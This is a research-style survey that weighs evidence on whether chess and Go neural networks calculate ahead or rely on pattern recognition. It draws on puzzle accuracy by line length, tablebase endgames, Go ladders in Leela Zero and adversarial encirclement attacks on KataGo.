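| AlphaZero | Ruoss and colleagues | 1777 | 1992 | 56.1% | 82.0% |
| T82 | Ruoss and colleagues | 2292 | 2418 | 88.6% | 95.9% |
| Leela-CNN (convolutional) | Monroe and colleagues | 2096 | 2168 | 82.1% | 92.5% |
| CF-240M (transformer) | Monroe and Chalmers | 2347 | 2385 | 93.5% | 97.6% |
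| BT4 (transformer) | Monroe and colleagues | 2374 | 2466 | 93.5% | 97.2% |

The DeepMind model's puzzle score ranges from 93.5% to 95.4% across these papers, so differences of a point or two between rows mean little.

Choosing moves by value is better than choosing them by policy in every row, by 38 to 215 Elo points, so one ply of explicit look-ahead finds good moves that the same network's policy misses. If the policy already reflected a full evaluation of every position one move away, evaluating those positions explicitly should add nothing.

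The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the value agent gets many more forward passes. The policy head also learned to match visit counts rather than to pick the move with the best value, which may explain part of the gap.

Ruoss and colleagues tested how the training target affects small models trained on equal amounts of data. Models that predicted the value of a position or of a move played about equally well. A model that learned only to predict Stockfish's best move was about 250 points weaker. Leela's policy head learns from visit counts, which carry more information than a single best move, so its disadvantage is probably smaller.

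A deeper search adds much more strength than a one-ply search. With 400 search iterations, T82 reached 2858 in the same tournament, 566 points above its policy alone. A player rated 566 points below an opponent scores about 4% against them. AlphaZero gained 693 points from search. Both gains are far smaller than the 2,130-point gap between AlphaGo Zero and its raw network, but the search budgets differ, and frequent draws pull chess ratings closer together.

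### Newer Leela networks

Leela Chess Zero's raw networks improved quickly once the project moved to transformers. *Transformer Progress* (2024), from the Leela project, rates the policies of successive networks against T78, Leela's strongest convolutional network. BT1, from August 2022, was 13 points stronger than T78, BT3 was 179 points stronger by October 2023, and BT4 was 270 points stronger by February 2024. BT4 has slightly fewer parameters than T78 and uses about 60% of the computation.

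Size explains only part of this. BT2 has fewer parameters than BT1 but is 110 points stronger, because it has more attention heads and was the first to use smolgen, the module that adjusts attention to suit the position. Both changes make it easier for the network to combine information from distant squares, which would be as useful for recognising a pattern spread across the board as for following a line of play.

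The Leela Chess Zero project also compared its networks with DeepMind's in *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024). The test used 1,000 hard Lichess puzzles, rated between 2200 and 2800, and took DeepMind's scores from DeepMind's paper. BT4 solved more of them by playing its top policy move than DeepMind's model did by evaluating every legal move. Monroe and colleagues count 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move for BT4 and 427 billion for DeepMind's model.

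Another pair of networks in that comparison, T2 and T80, have the same architecture, but reinforcement learning made T80's policy considerably better on the hardest puzzles. So a raw network can improve at difficult tactics without extra layers, as one would expect if training carries results back from deeper in the game.

In 2026, *Beyond Search-Imitation* described BT4 as the strongest of these searchless networks and tried to improve it by self-play without search. The best version gained about 17 Elo points after 2,000 training steps. That gain is probably slightly inflated, since this version was the best of many configurations. A separate version trained directly on puzzle solutions improved from 93.9% to 96.8% on a set of 100,000 puzzles but became 258 Elo points weaker at playing whole games.

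Puzzle scores and playing strength are therefore poor substitutes for each other. Monroe and Chalmers trained a small network, CF-6M, whose policy solves 65% of the puzzles. DeepMind's smallest model, which chooses moves by value, solves 86%, but CF-6M is about 100 points stronger in games.

### Why strong play fits both explanations

These results rule out a table of memorised positions as the explanation, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions in Ruoss and colleagues' test appeared in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that large transformers can approximate algorithms and are more than "mere" statistical pattern recognisers. The first claim seems right, at least for the algorithm's output. The second doesn't follow from playing strength, because a good pattern recogniser can also find familiar patterns in unfamiliar positions.

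Their experiment with depth has the same problem. They varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed, because more layers might let a network carry out more steps of a search. Puzzle accuracy was 55% with 2 layers, 41% with 4, 80% with 8, 81% with 16 and 80% with 32. But extra layers could also improve accuracy by letting the network build complicated patterns out of simpler ones.

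T82's policy is the strongest evidence for look-ahead among these ratings. With one forward pass, it is rated 300 points above AlphaZero's value agent and only 178 points below AlphaZero with 400 iterations of search. T82's single pass therefore makes up for much of a weaker network's search. Look-ahead could explain this, but so could better judgement of the position, because a player who sees at once that a move is bad doesn't need to calculate it.

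In some positions the network's evaluation is better than that of a very deep search. Monroe and Chalmers describe a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break down, from a game between Leela and Stockfish. CF-240M gives a probability of 92.8% to the only move that draws and a 76% chance to a draw. Stockfish had searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated the position as an easy win for the other side. No look-ahead that fits into 15 layers could have out-calculated Stockfish, so CF-240M must have recognised something about the position.

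Monroe and Chalmers also suggest that CF-240M can plan over the long term, because it finds all four king moves in grandmaster Nigel Short's famous march up the board. But it chooses each move in a separate forward pass, so it may never represent the whole march.

Strong networks also make mistakes that any reliable look-ahead would prevent. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* analyses a position where White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives that move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. BT4 very rarely misses a mate in one, but a program that checked every legal move for mate would never miss one, so whatever look-ahead BT4 has, it doesn't apply it reliably to every move.

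## Accuracy on chess puzzles as the winning line gets longer

A rating averages over every kind of position, including many where a player has nothing to calculate. Sorting puzzles by the length of the winning line should be more informative about look-ahead. A player who calculates will find a mate in two easier than a mate in five, because each extra move multiplies the variations and adds another chance to overlook something. A network that worked out moves one after another would also eventually run out of layers. If a network's accuracy stays level as the lines get longer, it is probably finding the moves some other way.

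A network that looks ahead should become less accurate as the winning line gets longer, but such a decline isn't much evidence of look-ahead. A network that relied on patterns would probably also do worse on longer lines, because a pattern that covers a long combination has more conditions to get right and long combinations are rarer in real games.

### How scoring and puzzle ratings distort the results

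Lichess counts a puzzle as solved only if every move by the solver is correct, and most research papers follow this rule. If a network finds the correct move 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will solve 90% of puzzles that require two player moves, 86% of those that require three and 81% of those that require four. The raw network chooses each move afresh, so this decline would appear even if every position in the line were equally easy.

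*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this effect in image-generating models trained on three million Lichess puzzles. Each model receives a picture of the board and colours the square a piece should leave and the square where it should land. These models differ greatly from Leela's policy network, but they also choose moves without search. The experiments scored first moves and whole lines separately.

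The image model found 62.5% of first moves and solved 38.3% of whole puzzles. If its errors on different moves were independent, it would have solved 33.1%. Errors therefore cluster, since some puzzles are hard throughout, and multiplying the accuracies for each move slightly overstates the decline. A second model, which generates a short video of the line, solved 25.8% of puzzles with three player moves and 12.3% of those with four or more, but its first-move accuracy was almost the same for both groups, at 57.4% and 57.1%.

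Puzzle ratings are also an unreliable measure of line length. On Lichess they depend on how often people fail, and people fail for several reasons. A two-move line that starts with a surprising quiet move can have a higher rating than a long series of obvious checks. Ruoss and colleagues and Sandmann and colleagues both break down their results by rating, and Sandmann and colleagues found that T82 solves fewer puzzles as the rating rises. But they found the same decline when they used the logit lens to read moves from each earlier layer of the network. The first layers have had almost no steps in which to look ahead, so a network can show this decline without looking ahead. Neither breakdown measures line length, so reading either as a decline with depth is an assumption.

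### A test on composed problems

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer p.b. (2024), applies the depth test to Leela's network in response to Jenner and colleagues' paper on look-ahead. It uses composed problems, which are invented rather than taken from games. Composers try to make the solution hard to guess, and the positions look unlike those in the network's training data, so a failure to generalise should be easier to notice.

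p.b. downloaded 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Many of them use invented rules, known as fairy chess. Removing these and checking the solutions with Stockfish left 54,424 problems in which White moves first and wins. In many of those, White is so far ahead that several moves win, and the difficulty lies in finding the fastest mate, which Leela's training doesn't ask for. p.b. therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with exactly one winning move. Of these, 1,274 are mates in fewer than ten moves.

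The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. Overall, it solved the deeper mates more often than the shallower ones, the opposite of what we would expect if it were calculating. p.b. attributes this to composers having to put the surprise into the first move of a short problem but being able to save it for later in a long one. That is plausible, but it weakens the test, because if the short problems have the strangest first moves, a network that calculated a few moves ahead might produce the same upward trend.

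The other half of the study used the value head. A network that picks the first move because it has found the forced mate should also predict a win. For the mates it solved, the network's average winning probability was about 40%, whatever their length, compared with about 30% for the mates it missed. These estimates also followed the material on the board. Among the solved problems, the average dropped to zero when White was far enough behind in material, even though White had a forced win.

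p.b. concluded that the network registers tactical possibilities without establishing that they win, and that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of its success at puzzles. The post does allow for a mixture, in which pattern recognition does most of the work and some general look-ahead occasionally contributes.

This argument assumes that the information the policy head uses to choose a move also reaches the value head. The two share nearly all their layers, but training doesn't force their outputs to agree. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) describes a disagreement in an older, convolutional Leela network. White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. Advancing the pawn to d4 wins, while moving the king to b3 only draws. The policy head gives the pawn move 35.6% and the king move 34.8%. The value head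 rates the king move slightly higher, at 0.15 against 0.11 on a scale from −1 to +1, and the engine needs about 2,700 search iterations to settle on the pawn move. So a network's policy head can rank a winning move first even when its value head gives little sign of a win.

### Jenner's reply and the question of filtering

Erik Jenner, first author of the look-ahead paper, replied that the problems were probably too hard. Jenner guessed that the network often doesn't "know what's going on" in them and gets the first move right partly by luck, because the move looks natural even to a player who can't see why it works. If so, a low estimate of its winning chances is unsurprising. Jenner and colleagues had tried to avoid such cases in their experiments by discarding any puzzle where a much weaker network also found the first move. In the remaining puzzles, a correct answer is better evidence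 that the stronger network detected the tactic.

p.b. had considered the same filter but expected an objection to it. Someone could complain that the test had deliberately selected problems that such networks are bad at, and then reported that a bigger network is bad at them too. That is a fair worry about accuracy, which the filter would push down. It matters less for the winning estimates, because there the comparison would be among problems that the network *did* solve. If the estimates stayed near 40% on problems that a weak network couldn't guess, p.b.'s case would be much stronger. As it stands, the 40% is an average over an unknown number of lucky guesses.

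By the end, their views were close. Jenner thought it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, but did not think such specific puzzles could rule out a larger part. p.b. also proposed an experiment with helpmates, problems where both sides cooperate to get one king mated. A general look-ahead mechanism should adapt to these after a little extra training, while patterns learned against a resisting opponent should be nearly useless. Jenner expected the network to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly by reusing things closer to patterns. p.b. agreed that the result would probably be hard to interpret.

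### Mates from real games

On mate puzzles from Lichess games, accuracy falls as the mate gets longer. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports how often BT4, a strong Leela transformer, solves them without search, using 20,000 puzzles for each length up to four moves and 5,000 mates in five. Razlighi and colleagues report their two models' first-move accuracy on 2,200 mates.

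| Length of mate | BT4 | Image model, first move | Video model, first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 97.0% | 85.3% | 87.2% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 69.6% | 76.7% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 64.4% (4 or more) | 64.4% (4 or more) |
| 5 | 70.7% | – | – |

The BT4 figures come without a definition of a solved puzzle, which could require only the correct first move or the whole line. If they are first-move scores, accuracy falls steeply with depth. If they are whole-line scores, some of the decline occurs because longer lines have more moves to get right, and a rough calculation can correct for this. After the correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If the rest of the puzzle is as hard as an average mate in four, first-move accuracy on mates in five is 70.7% divided by 77.6%, or 91%. The same calculation gives 97% for mates in two, 92% for mates in three and 87% for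 mates in four. By this estimate, first-move accuracy falls up to mates in four and then stops falling. The assumption is crude, so the change from mates in four to mates in five shouldn't carry much weight, but the calculation shows how much the apparent decline depends on the scoring rule.

The image and video models find the first move less often as the mate gets longer, and compounding cannot explain a drop in accuracy on a single move. But the group with the longest mates contains only 90 puzzles. Both models also find the first move more often in these long mates than in puzzles that don't end in mate, where they score 56% and 58%. The kind of tactic seems to matter at least as much as its length, perhaps because mating attacks tend to begin with checks.

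### How far a solver needs to look

The length of a mate can overstate how much calculation a puzzle requires. A player may choose the first move of a mate in five after seeing only that it wins a queen. Razlighi and colleagues therefore also sorted their 10,000 test puzzles by the shallowest search depth at which Stockfish picks the right move.

Stockfish needs only depth 1 for 7,748 of the puzzles, and the video model finds the first move in 69.2% of these. Its accuracy is 47.5% on puzzles that need a depth of 2 or 3, 44.1% at 4 or 5, 41.0% at 6 to 9, and 44.8% at 10 to 30. Accuracy therefore drops sharply after depth 1 and then stays nearly flat. A simple rule produces a similar curve: give mate if possible, otherwise make the best capture, and otherwise give a check. It finds 42.3% of the answers at depth 1 and between 19% and 24% at every greater depth. Since the rule doesn't take the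 opponent's reply into account, a curve of this shape doesn't require look-ahead.

Ratings explain much of the remaining difference. The 462 puzzles that need a depth of 6 or more have an average rating of 2232, against 1649 for the rest. Within bands of similar rating, the video model solves these deep puzzles only 2.4 percentage points less often than the others, and the image model 8.3 points less often. (Stockfish's depth 1 is a generous baseline, because the engine still follows captures until the position is quiet and then evaluates it with a network trained on deeper searches.)

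Razlighi and colleagues trained one video model to draw only the first move and another to draw the whole line, including the opponent's replies. With a million puzzles each, the first-move model found 33.7% of first moves and the whole-line model found 41.7%. The improvement was 14.7 points on puzzles with a single player move but only 6.3 points on those with four or more. Learning to look further ahead should have helped most on the long puzzles, so the overall improvement is weak evidence of learned planning.

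Endgames with very few pieces allow a cleaner test, because databases called tablebases contain perfect play for every position. Haque and colleagues used them to test the older Leela network on all the positions that offer a real choice in nine kinds of endgame. They define decision depth in a won position as the number of plies to mate, and in a drawn position as the length of the longest loss that a wrong move would allow. The network chooses only one move per position, so errors don't accumulate over a sequence of moves. A move counts as a mistake only if it throws away a win or a draw.

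With king and queen against king and rook, the raw network made 4,011 mistakes in about 1.58 million positions. With 400 search iterations per move, the engine made 46, all at large decision depths, as one would expect from a program that looks a limited number of moves ahead. The raw network's mistakes were instead most frequent at depths that few positions have, even when those depths were small. In the thesis version of *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque (2021) concludes that the raw network's accuracy is more closely tied to the number of positions at a given depth than to the depth itself.

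If depths that are common in the tablebase were also common in training, the raw network's errors depended mainly on how much training it had at each depth. Nobody checked that assumption, and Haque and colleagues list counting the training positions as future work. The result comes from a convolutional network on boards with at most five pieces. Transformers such as T82 and BT4 might behave differently in a crowded middlegame.

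### Unfamiliar positions and chess variants

If practice matters that much, positions unlike the training data should weaken a raw network more than a program that searches. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested this in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, using a 270-million-parameter transformer trained to predict Stockfish's best move. They removed 2.5 million positions from a training set of about 528 million, taking out those with piece sets that only pawn promotion can produce, such as three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same colour.

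At first sight, the transformer handled puzzles with the excluded piece sets well. It solved 54.7% of 1,000 such puzzles, compared with 58.8% of 1,000 ordinary ones, counting a puzzle as solved only if it got the whole line right. The true gap may be a little larger, because the unfamiliar puzzles had slightly shorter lines, averaging 3.4 plies against 3.7. The transformer chose legal moves in 99.6% of the unfamiliar puzzles, and all its illegal moves involved a pinned piece, which can't move without exposing its own king.

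The transformer failed on much stranger boards. Mészáros and colleagues set up positions with 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks against a lone black king. The transformer still played legal moves 90% of the time, but it matched Stockfish's first choice in only 2% of positions. That is a harsh measure when many moves may win, as seems likely here, but the transformer's move was among Stockfish's top ten only 14% of the time.

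Whole games give a more direct comparison with search. In Chess960, the pieces on the back rank start in a random order and the rules are otherwise almost unchanged. Mészáros and colleagues ran tournaments against versions of Stockfish weakened to different skill levels. The transformer finished between levels 2 and 3 in standard chess, but between levels 0 and 1 in Chess960, below opponents it had beaten comfortably in the standard tournament. Its Lichess ratings in the two games were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because human opponents also lose the benefit of memorised openings in Chess960, while Stockfish searches for the best move the same way in both games.

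The transformer did worst in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. It came last, behind five weakened versions of a Stockfish variant programmed with the rules. It still won 76 of its 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White, without having trained on the game.

The Chess960 result shows that this transformer's moves depend on familiar positions in a way that Stockfish's don't, but the transformer could still be looking ahead. A network that looked ahead would still need learned judgement to choose which moves to consider and to evaluate the final position, and that judgement would also be less reliable in unfamiliar positions. This transformer is also much weaker than T82 or BT4. Its standard Lichess rating for very fast games is higher than that of only about half of the site's players.

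Small changes to ordinary positions test the narrower question of whether a network switches moves when a familiar tactic stops working. In one puzzle from Razlighi and colleagues, the image model correctly sacrificed a rook on h6 to force mate in three. When they added a white bishop on c3, which guards h8 and so makes queen to h8 immediate mate, the model played that instead.

They repeated this kind of test on a large scale by removing one piece from a puzzle or moving it to a neighbouring square, then using Stockfish to check whether the best move had changed. When the original move was still best, the image model kept it 94.7% of the time. When another move had become best, the model kept the old move 35.9% of the time and found the new one 43.6% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a random legal move. Copying the answer from the most similar training position kept the old move nearly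 as often when it was no longer best (32%) as when it still was (36%).

The model therefore isn't just recalling the nearest position it has seen. But it could make the same switch from the rook sacrifice to the queen move, without following either line to mate, by using a stored pattern that includes the condition "a white piece guards h8".

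## Go ladders and other long sequences that networks misjudge

A ladder in Go is a forced chase that can last more than 40 plies. Its outcome can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board from where it starts. Beginners learn to read ladders early, yet some of the strongest Go programs have misjudged them, even with tree search.

### How a ladder works

Players take turns placing stones on the intersections of the board. The empty points next to a stone or a chain of connected stones are its liberties. A chain with one liberty left is in atari, and the opponent can capture it by filling that liberty.

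The ladder below comes from xela's *How LZ reads out ladders*, an amateur player's test of Leela Zero's networks. Black's stones are X and White's are O. (Go boards skip the letter I.)

```
     C D E F G H J K
  8  . . . . . . . .
  7  . . . . O . . .
  6  . . . O X X O .
  5  X O O X X O . .
  4  X X O X O . . .
  3  . O X O . . . .
  2  . X X O . . . .
```

The chase began when White played G4, putting the black stone on F4 in atari. Black extended to F5, which gave the chain two liberties, F6 and G5. White took F6, leaving only G5. The next moves were Black G5, White H5, Black G6, White G7, Black H6 and White J6. Black is in atari again and can only run to H7. Every four plies, the shape repeats one point higher and one point to the right.

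If nothing interferes, the chain eventually runs into the edge of the board or into white stones, and White captures all of it. On xela's first board, White has stones at the far end of the path, on P17 and R16, so the ladder works. On the second board, Black has a stone on Q16, called a ladder breaker. Black's 21st escaping move, 42 plies after the chase began, connects to this stone, and White can no longer keep the chain in atari. A broken ladder is usually a disaster for the attacker, whose stones along the path now have many weaknesses.

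People can read a long ladder because each side has only one sensible move at a time and the shape keeps repeating, so they only have to follow the diagonal until it meets a stone. Facebook AI Research (2019), the group that built ELF OpenGo, says human players commonly look 30 or more moves ahead.

In MikeKyle's forum thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, one participant says that people don't read out most ladders but apply a "rule of six", checking for stones in a band six lines wide along the path. Another strong amateur replied that they didn't do this themselves. A third participant suggests that a network could learn a similar shortcut by finding the nearest stone along each diagonal and checking which player's is closer. This would take several layers working together, but the network would not need to represent any of the 42 plies. Judging a ladder correctly is therefore not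 enough to show that a network looks ahead.

When a network decides whether to play G4, the ladder hasn't started, so the board shows only the stone on F4 and perhaps a breaker 12 rows away. In a convolutional network where information moves at most two points per block, the breaker can affect the activations at G4 only after about six blocks. A 20-block network has enough range for that, but its roughly 40 convolutions are too few to work through 42 plies in sequence at one ply per layer. It would have to handle several plies at once or use a shortcut.

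### Late learning in AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo

As a participant in MikeKyle's thread explains, two of the original AlphaGo's inputs checked for ladders, and DeepMind removed these inputs from AlphaGo Zero to show that a program could play at the top level without hand-made features. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only much later in training, although they are among the first things people learn about Go.

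ELF OpenGo also started without ladder inputs. To track its progress, Tian and colleagues collected 100 games with difficult ladders from a server where Go programs, including an early version of ELF OpenGo, had played each other. From each game they took the position that decided the ladder and rotated and reflected it to make eight versions. They then measured how often the program chose a wrong move at successive stages of training.

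Training used 1.5 million batches of positions. The learning rate, which sets how much each batch changes the weights, fell to a tenth of its previous value after 500,000 batches and again after a million. Ladder play generally improved while the learning rate stayed constant, got worse after a cut, and then recovered. The program still made ladder mistakes late in training, whereas its agreement with professional players' moves levelled off at about 46% after only 125,000 batches.

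Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 iterations per move generally reduced the mistakes, but some remained. The full engine, which combines the network with search, made these mistakes, and the raw network would presumably do worse. An early version of ELF OpenGo still won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. Its estimate of its winning chances sometimes dropped suddenly during those games, which Tian and colleagues take as a sign of weaknesses such as ladders.

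Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are badly suited to ladders and memorise particular situations instead. Facebook AI Research suggests more specifically that each extra length of ladder needs extra training. This would fit the way self-play carries results back a few plies at a time. If the network can't generalise from a 20-ply ladder to a 24-ply one, it can't learn the longer ladder until it appears in training. A network with a general method should master many lengths at about the same time.

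The published results don't test this, because their error rates combine short and long ladders. The setbacks after the learning-rate cuts aren't strong evidence of memorising either, since ELF OpenGo's strength against other programs also fluctuated throughout training.

Facebook AI Research also blames the search. Even if each correct move has a high probability, the chance of picking all of them in a long line is low. At 95% per move, the chance of getting 40 in a row is about 13%. MCTS does better than this calculation implies because it returns to lines that look promising. But an iteration normally adds only one position to the tree, so reading a 42-ply ladder takes about 42 iterations on the same line. The search will keep returning to that line only if the network's evaluations along the way are favorable enough.

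### Seven Leela Zero networks on two boards

xela compared seven Leela Zero networks from different stages of the project, running 2,000 search iterations for each test. This was a hobbyist's experiment on a few closely related positions, so the results are illustrative. On the first board the ladder works and White should start it with G4. On the second it is broken and G4 is a mistake. The last column concerns the first board after White has played G4, when running to F5 is a mistake for Black.

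| Network | Blocks | Policy on G4, working ladder | Policy on G4, broken ladder | Visits to G4, broken ladder | Policy on F5, working ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LZ-45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | 239 | 60% |
| LZ-57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | 494 | 31% |
| LZ-91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | 494 | 59% |
| LZ-116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | 1,852 | 19% |
| LZ-157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | 1,983 | 1% |
| LZ-173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | 1,943 | 5% |
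| LZ-258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | 4 | not visited |

Only the 40-block network's policy distinguishes a working ladder from a broken one. The policy's probability for the correct ladder move, G4, rises from 28% in the oldest network to 97% in the newest, but every network up to 20 blocks gives G4 almost the same probability when the ladder is broken. These networks had learned that G4 is often a good move in this kind of corner, without taking the far end of the ladder into account.

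The small networks depended on search. LZ-57 and LZ-91 read the ladder to its end and chose correctly on both boards, though LZ-57 needed a little over 500 iterations to reject the broken ladder. LZ-45 also avoided the broken ladder, but probably without reading it correctly, since it preferred the same alternative, C3, when the ladder worked. Its preference didn't change after a million iterations. LZ-45 had trained on 1.5 million games and could challenge strong amateurs.

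The networks with 10, 15 and 20 blocks did worst on the broken ladder. LZ-116 gave Black's escape to F5 a probability of only 6%, so the move received 34 visits, which took the search about halfway along the ladder. There the value head estimated White's chance of winning at 79%, and the search stopped exploring the line before it reached the breaker. LZ-116 has enough blocks for information about Q16 to reach the other end of the ladder, so range alone can't explain the error.

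The value head could be badly wrong even at the end of a ladder. In a working ladder, LZ-91 gave Black a 69% chance of winning in a position where White's next move would capture the whole chain. After that move, its estimate of White's chance rose to 100%. A value head that accounted for captures even one ply ahead would not have made this mistake.

xela wondered whether a bigger network might simply solve the problem. LZ-258 is twice as deep as LZ-173, but it also trained for longer and on newer games, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Another player in the thread, Uberdude, pointed out that LZ-258 might have learned only that a black stone in the top right corner is good for Black in such ladders. Uberdude suggested moving the stone one point at a time until it stopped being a breaker, to see whether the network's answer changed at the right place. That test would rule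 out a crude association, although a network that scanned the diagonals could still pass it without looking ahead.

xela also noticed that the networks often made continuing a ladder their top choice even after giving the first escape a very low probability. A likely reason is that strong programs seldom run from a working ladder. In their training games, a chain that has already started to run usually has a good reason to keep running. Self-play may therefore provide few examples of failed escapes once the program is strong enough to avoid them.

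### How a low prior keeps search from correcting an error

Enough search will in principle correct any mistake in the policy, but this may take far too long because a move that the policy gives a tiny prior also gets a tiny exploration bonus.

Suppose Black's escape has a prior of 0.0001 and looks 0.3 worse than the best alternative, on the scale from −1 to +1, and that the constant $c$ is 2. If the best alternative already has most of the visits, its own bonus is negligible. The escape then gets its $n$th visit only when

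$$\frac{2 \times 0.0001 \times \sqrt{N}}{n} > 0.3$$

where $N$ is the number of visits to all of Black's moves in that position. The first visit comes after about 2.25 million iterations. The number needed grows with the square of $n$, so the 40th visit would come after about 3.6 billion. If the value head recognised after a few plies that the ladder was broken, the escape's average value would rise and visits would come much sooner. But if the value head is wrong until near the end, the search has to read nearly the whole ladder before it gets any sign that the line deserves more attention.

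A player called ez4u posted a real case in xela's thread, using a slightly later network, LZ-266. White had started a working ladder, and Black played a stone near its far end that broke it. White needed to deal with the ladder, but Leela Zero preferred a local reply that left it broken. After 1.3 million iterations, the search had tried Black's escape after that reply only three times. When ez4u played the escape on the board, the engine found the problem within about 2,000 iterations. The search could read the ladder from that position, but the policy's low prior on the escape had kept it from exploring the move earlier. Running from a working ladder is almost always bad, so a low prior is usually right, but here the new stone had changed the ladder's result.

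Programs add exploration during training to counter this problem, but it helps little with long ladders. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* describes how KataGo, in addition to adding random noise at the root, gives each root move it has tried a minimum number of visits. For a move with a prior of 1% after noise in a 1,000-iteration search, that minimum is between four and five. This is enough for the search to notice a tactic that works within a few moves, but for a 40-ply ladder it would still depend on the value head recognising the result early.

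### KataGo's ladder inputs

KataGo avoids much of the difficulty by using ordinary code to find ladders before the network runs, including for positions deep in the search tree, and giving the network the results as input. In the version that *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* describes, four of the 18 board-sized input planes concern ladders, defined as captures by repeated, inescapable atari. Three mark the stones that a ladder can capture now, could capture one turn ago, and could capture two turns ago. The fourth marks moves that catch the opponent in a ladder.

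This matters in cases like ez4u's because the ladder plane changes when Black plays the breaker, so the network doesn't have to detect a distant stone's effect by itself. ez4u tried the same position in KataGo with a 15-block network, which handled it in 252 iterations.

*A new run of KataGo released*, another forum thread, points out that the network must still learn how to use the information. Knowing that a stone can be captured in a ladder doesn't settle whether capturing it is the best move, or how valuable a threat to break the ladder would be.

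Removing all of KataGo's game-specific inputs, along with two small adjustments to how it ends games, lowered its rating by 161 Elo points in a short training run. The full version reached the weaker version's final strength with about two-thirds as much training. The inputs describe liberties, permanently safe areas and other features as well as ladders, so this result doesn't show how much the ladder planes contribute.

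A network can learn ladders without these planes, as AlphaGo Zero eventually did, but learning them from self-play takes much more computation than running a short piece of code. KataGo's skill with ladders isn't evidence of look-ahead inside its network, because a conventional program has already read out the ladders and given the network the results. Leela Zero's network doesn't receive these planes, so it is better for studying the activations behind ladder judgements.

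The planes also cover only chases in which every attacking move is an atari. They don't encode whether a large group will survive a slower attack.

### Encircled groups

Wang and colleagues found a much more damaging weakness of this kind. After blocking the early-passing trick that had beaten KataGo's raw network, they trained a new adversary that wins in a different way. It builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds that ring from outside and captures it.

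Against the strongest KataGo network of the time, the adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo didn't search and 97.3% when it used 4,096 visits per move. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. People can easily copy the strategy. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. In one case, the researcher won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

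This error differs from misreading a ladder, where the outcome depends on a long series of forced moves that have not yet been played. Here the threatened ring may be visible for dozens of moves, and for most of that time neither side's next move is forced. To judge whether the ring is in danger, a player counts its liberties, compares them with those of the surrounding stones, and checks whether it has two eyes, the separate enclosed spaces that make a group permanently safe. All of this information is on the current board but spread over a large area.

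KataGo's inputs mark chains with one, two or three liberties, so the network has to work out larger counts itself. The error may occur because the network combines information from stone to stone along a chain and counts the same liberties more than once when the chain closes into a ring. Wang and colleagues didn't establish the mechanism, but they compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differ by one stone, so that the ring is complete in only one. The activations stayed fairly similar through layer 25, then differed strongly in a few channels at layer 26.

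For most of the game, KataGo's value head usually gave KataGo a winning probability above 99%. It then switched to predicting a loss, often only one move before the capture. If the value head drew on reliable look-ahead of even three plies, its prediction should have changed sooner. But most of the error arises much earlier, when recognising the danger requires counting rather than following a forced line.

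A ladder is narrow, so a few dozen visits can settle it if they all go to the right line. Search struggles with a slow encirclement because it can happen in many different orders, with many unrelated moves available to both sides. The search therefore relies on the value head for most of the process, and the value head makes the same mistake throughout the tree.

### Attempts to fix the encirclement error

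In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from encirclement positions. The original adversary soon stopped working, and by May 2023 it won none of 50 games against a network using just 32 visits per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued the attacks on later networks. By then, the developers had raised the share of special starting positions to a few tenths of a percent.

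| KataGo network | Visits per move | Games won by an adversary using encirclement |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The numbers show that practice against known versions of the attack didn't protect KataGo against new ones. Each row has a differently trained adversary, so comparing rows doesn't reveal whether KataGo was becoming more or less vulnerable.

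Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of attack and defence. The final network beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the network, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits. The new rings differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. To people these differences are subtle and make the attack no harder to stop, but the network couldn't reliably defend against the new rings. Facebook AI Research had suggested a similar problem in ELF OpenGo, that it learned each length of ladder separately, but here there is direct experimental evidence of the failure to generalise.

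Convolution isn't the root cause of the encirclement error, because Tseng and colleagues found the same error in a Go program that uses a transformer instead. They trained this program because convolution builds up a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, which made it an obvious possible cause. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies the research, the transformer program plays just below superhuman level with 32,768 visits per move. The original adversary beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a version trained against it won 78% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likelier cause, because a program that meets only opponents with the same blind spot gets little training signal to correct it. They didn't test whether convolution slows the learning of ladders.

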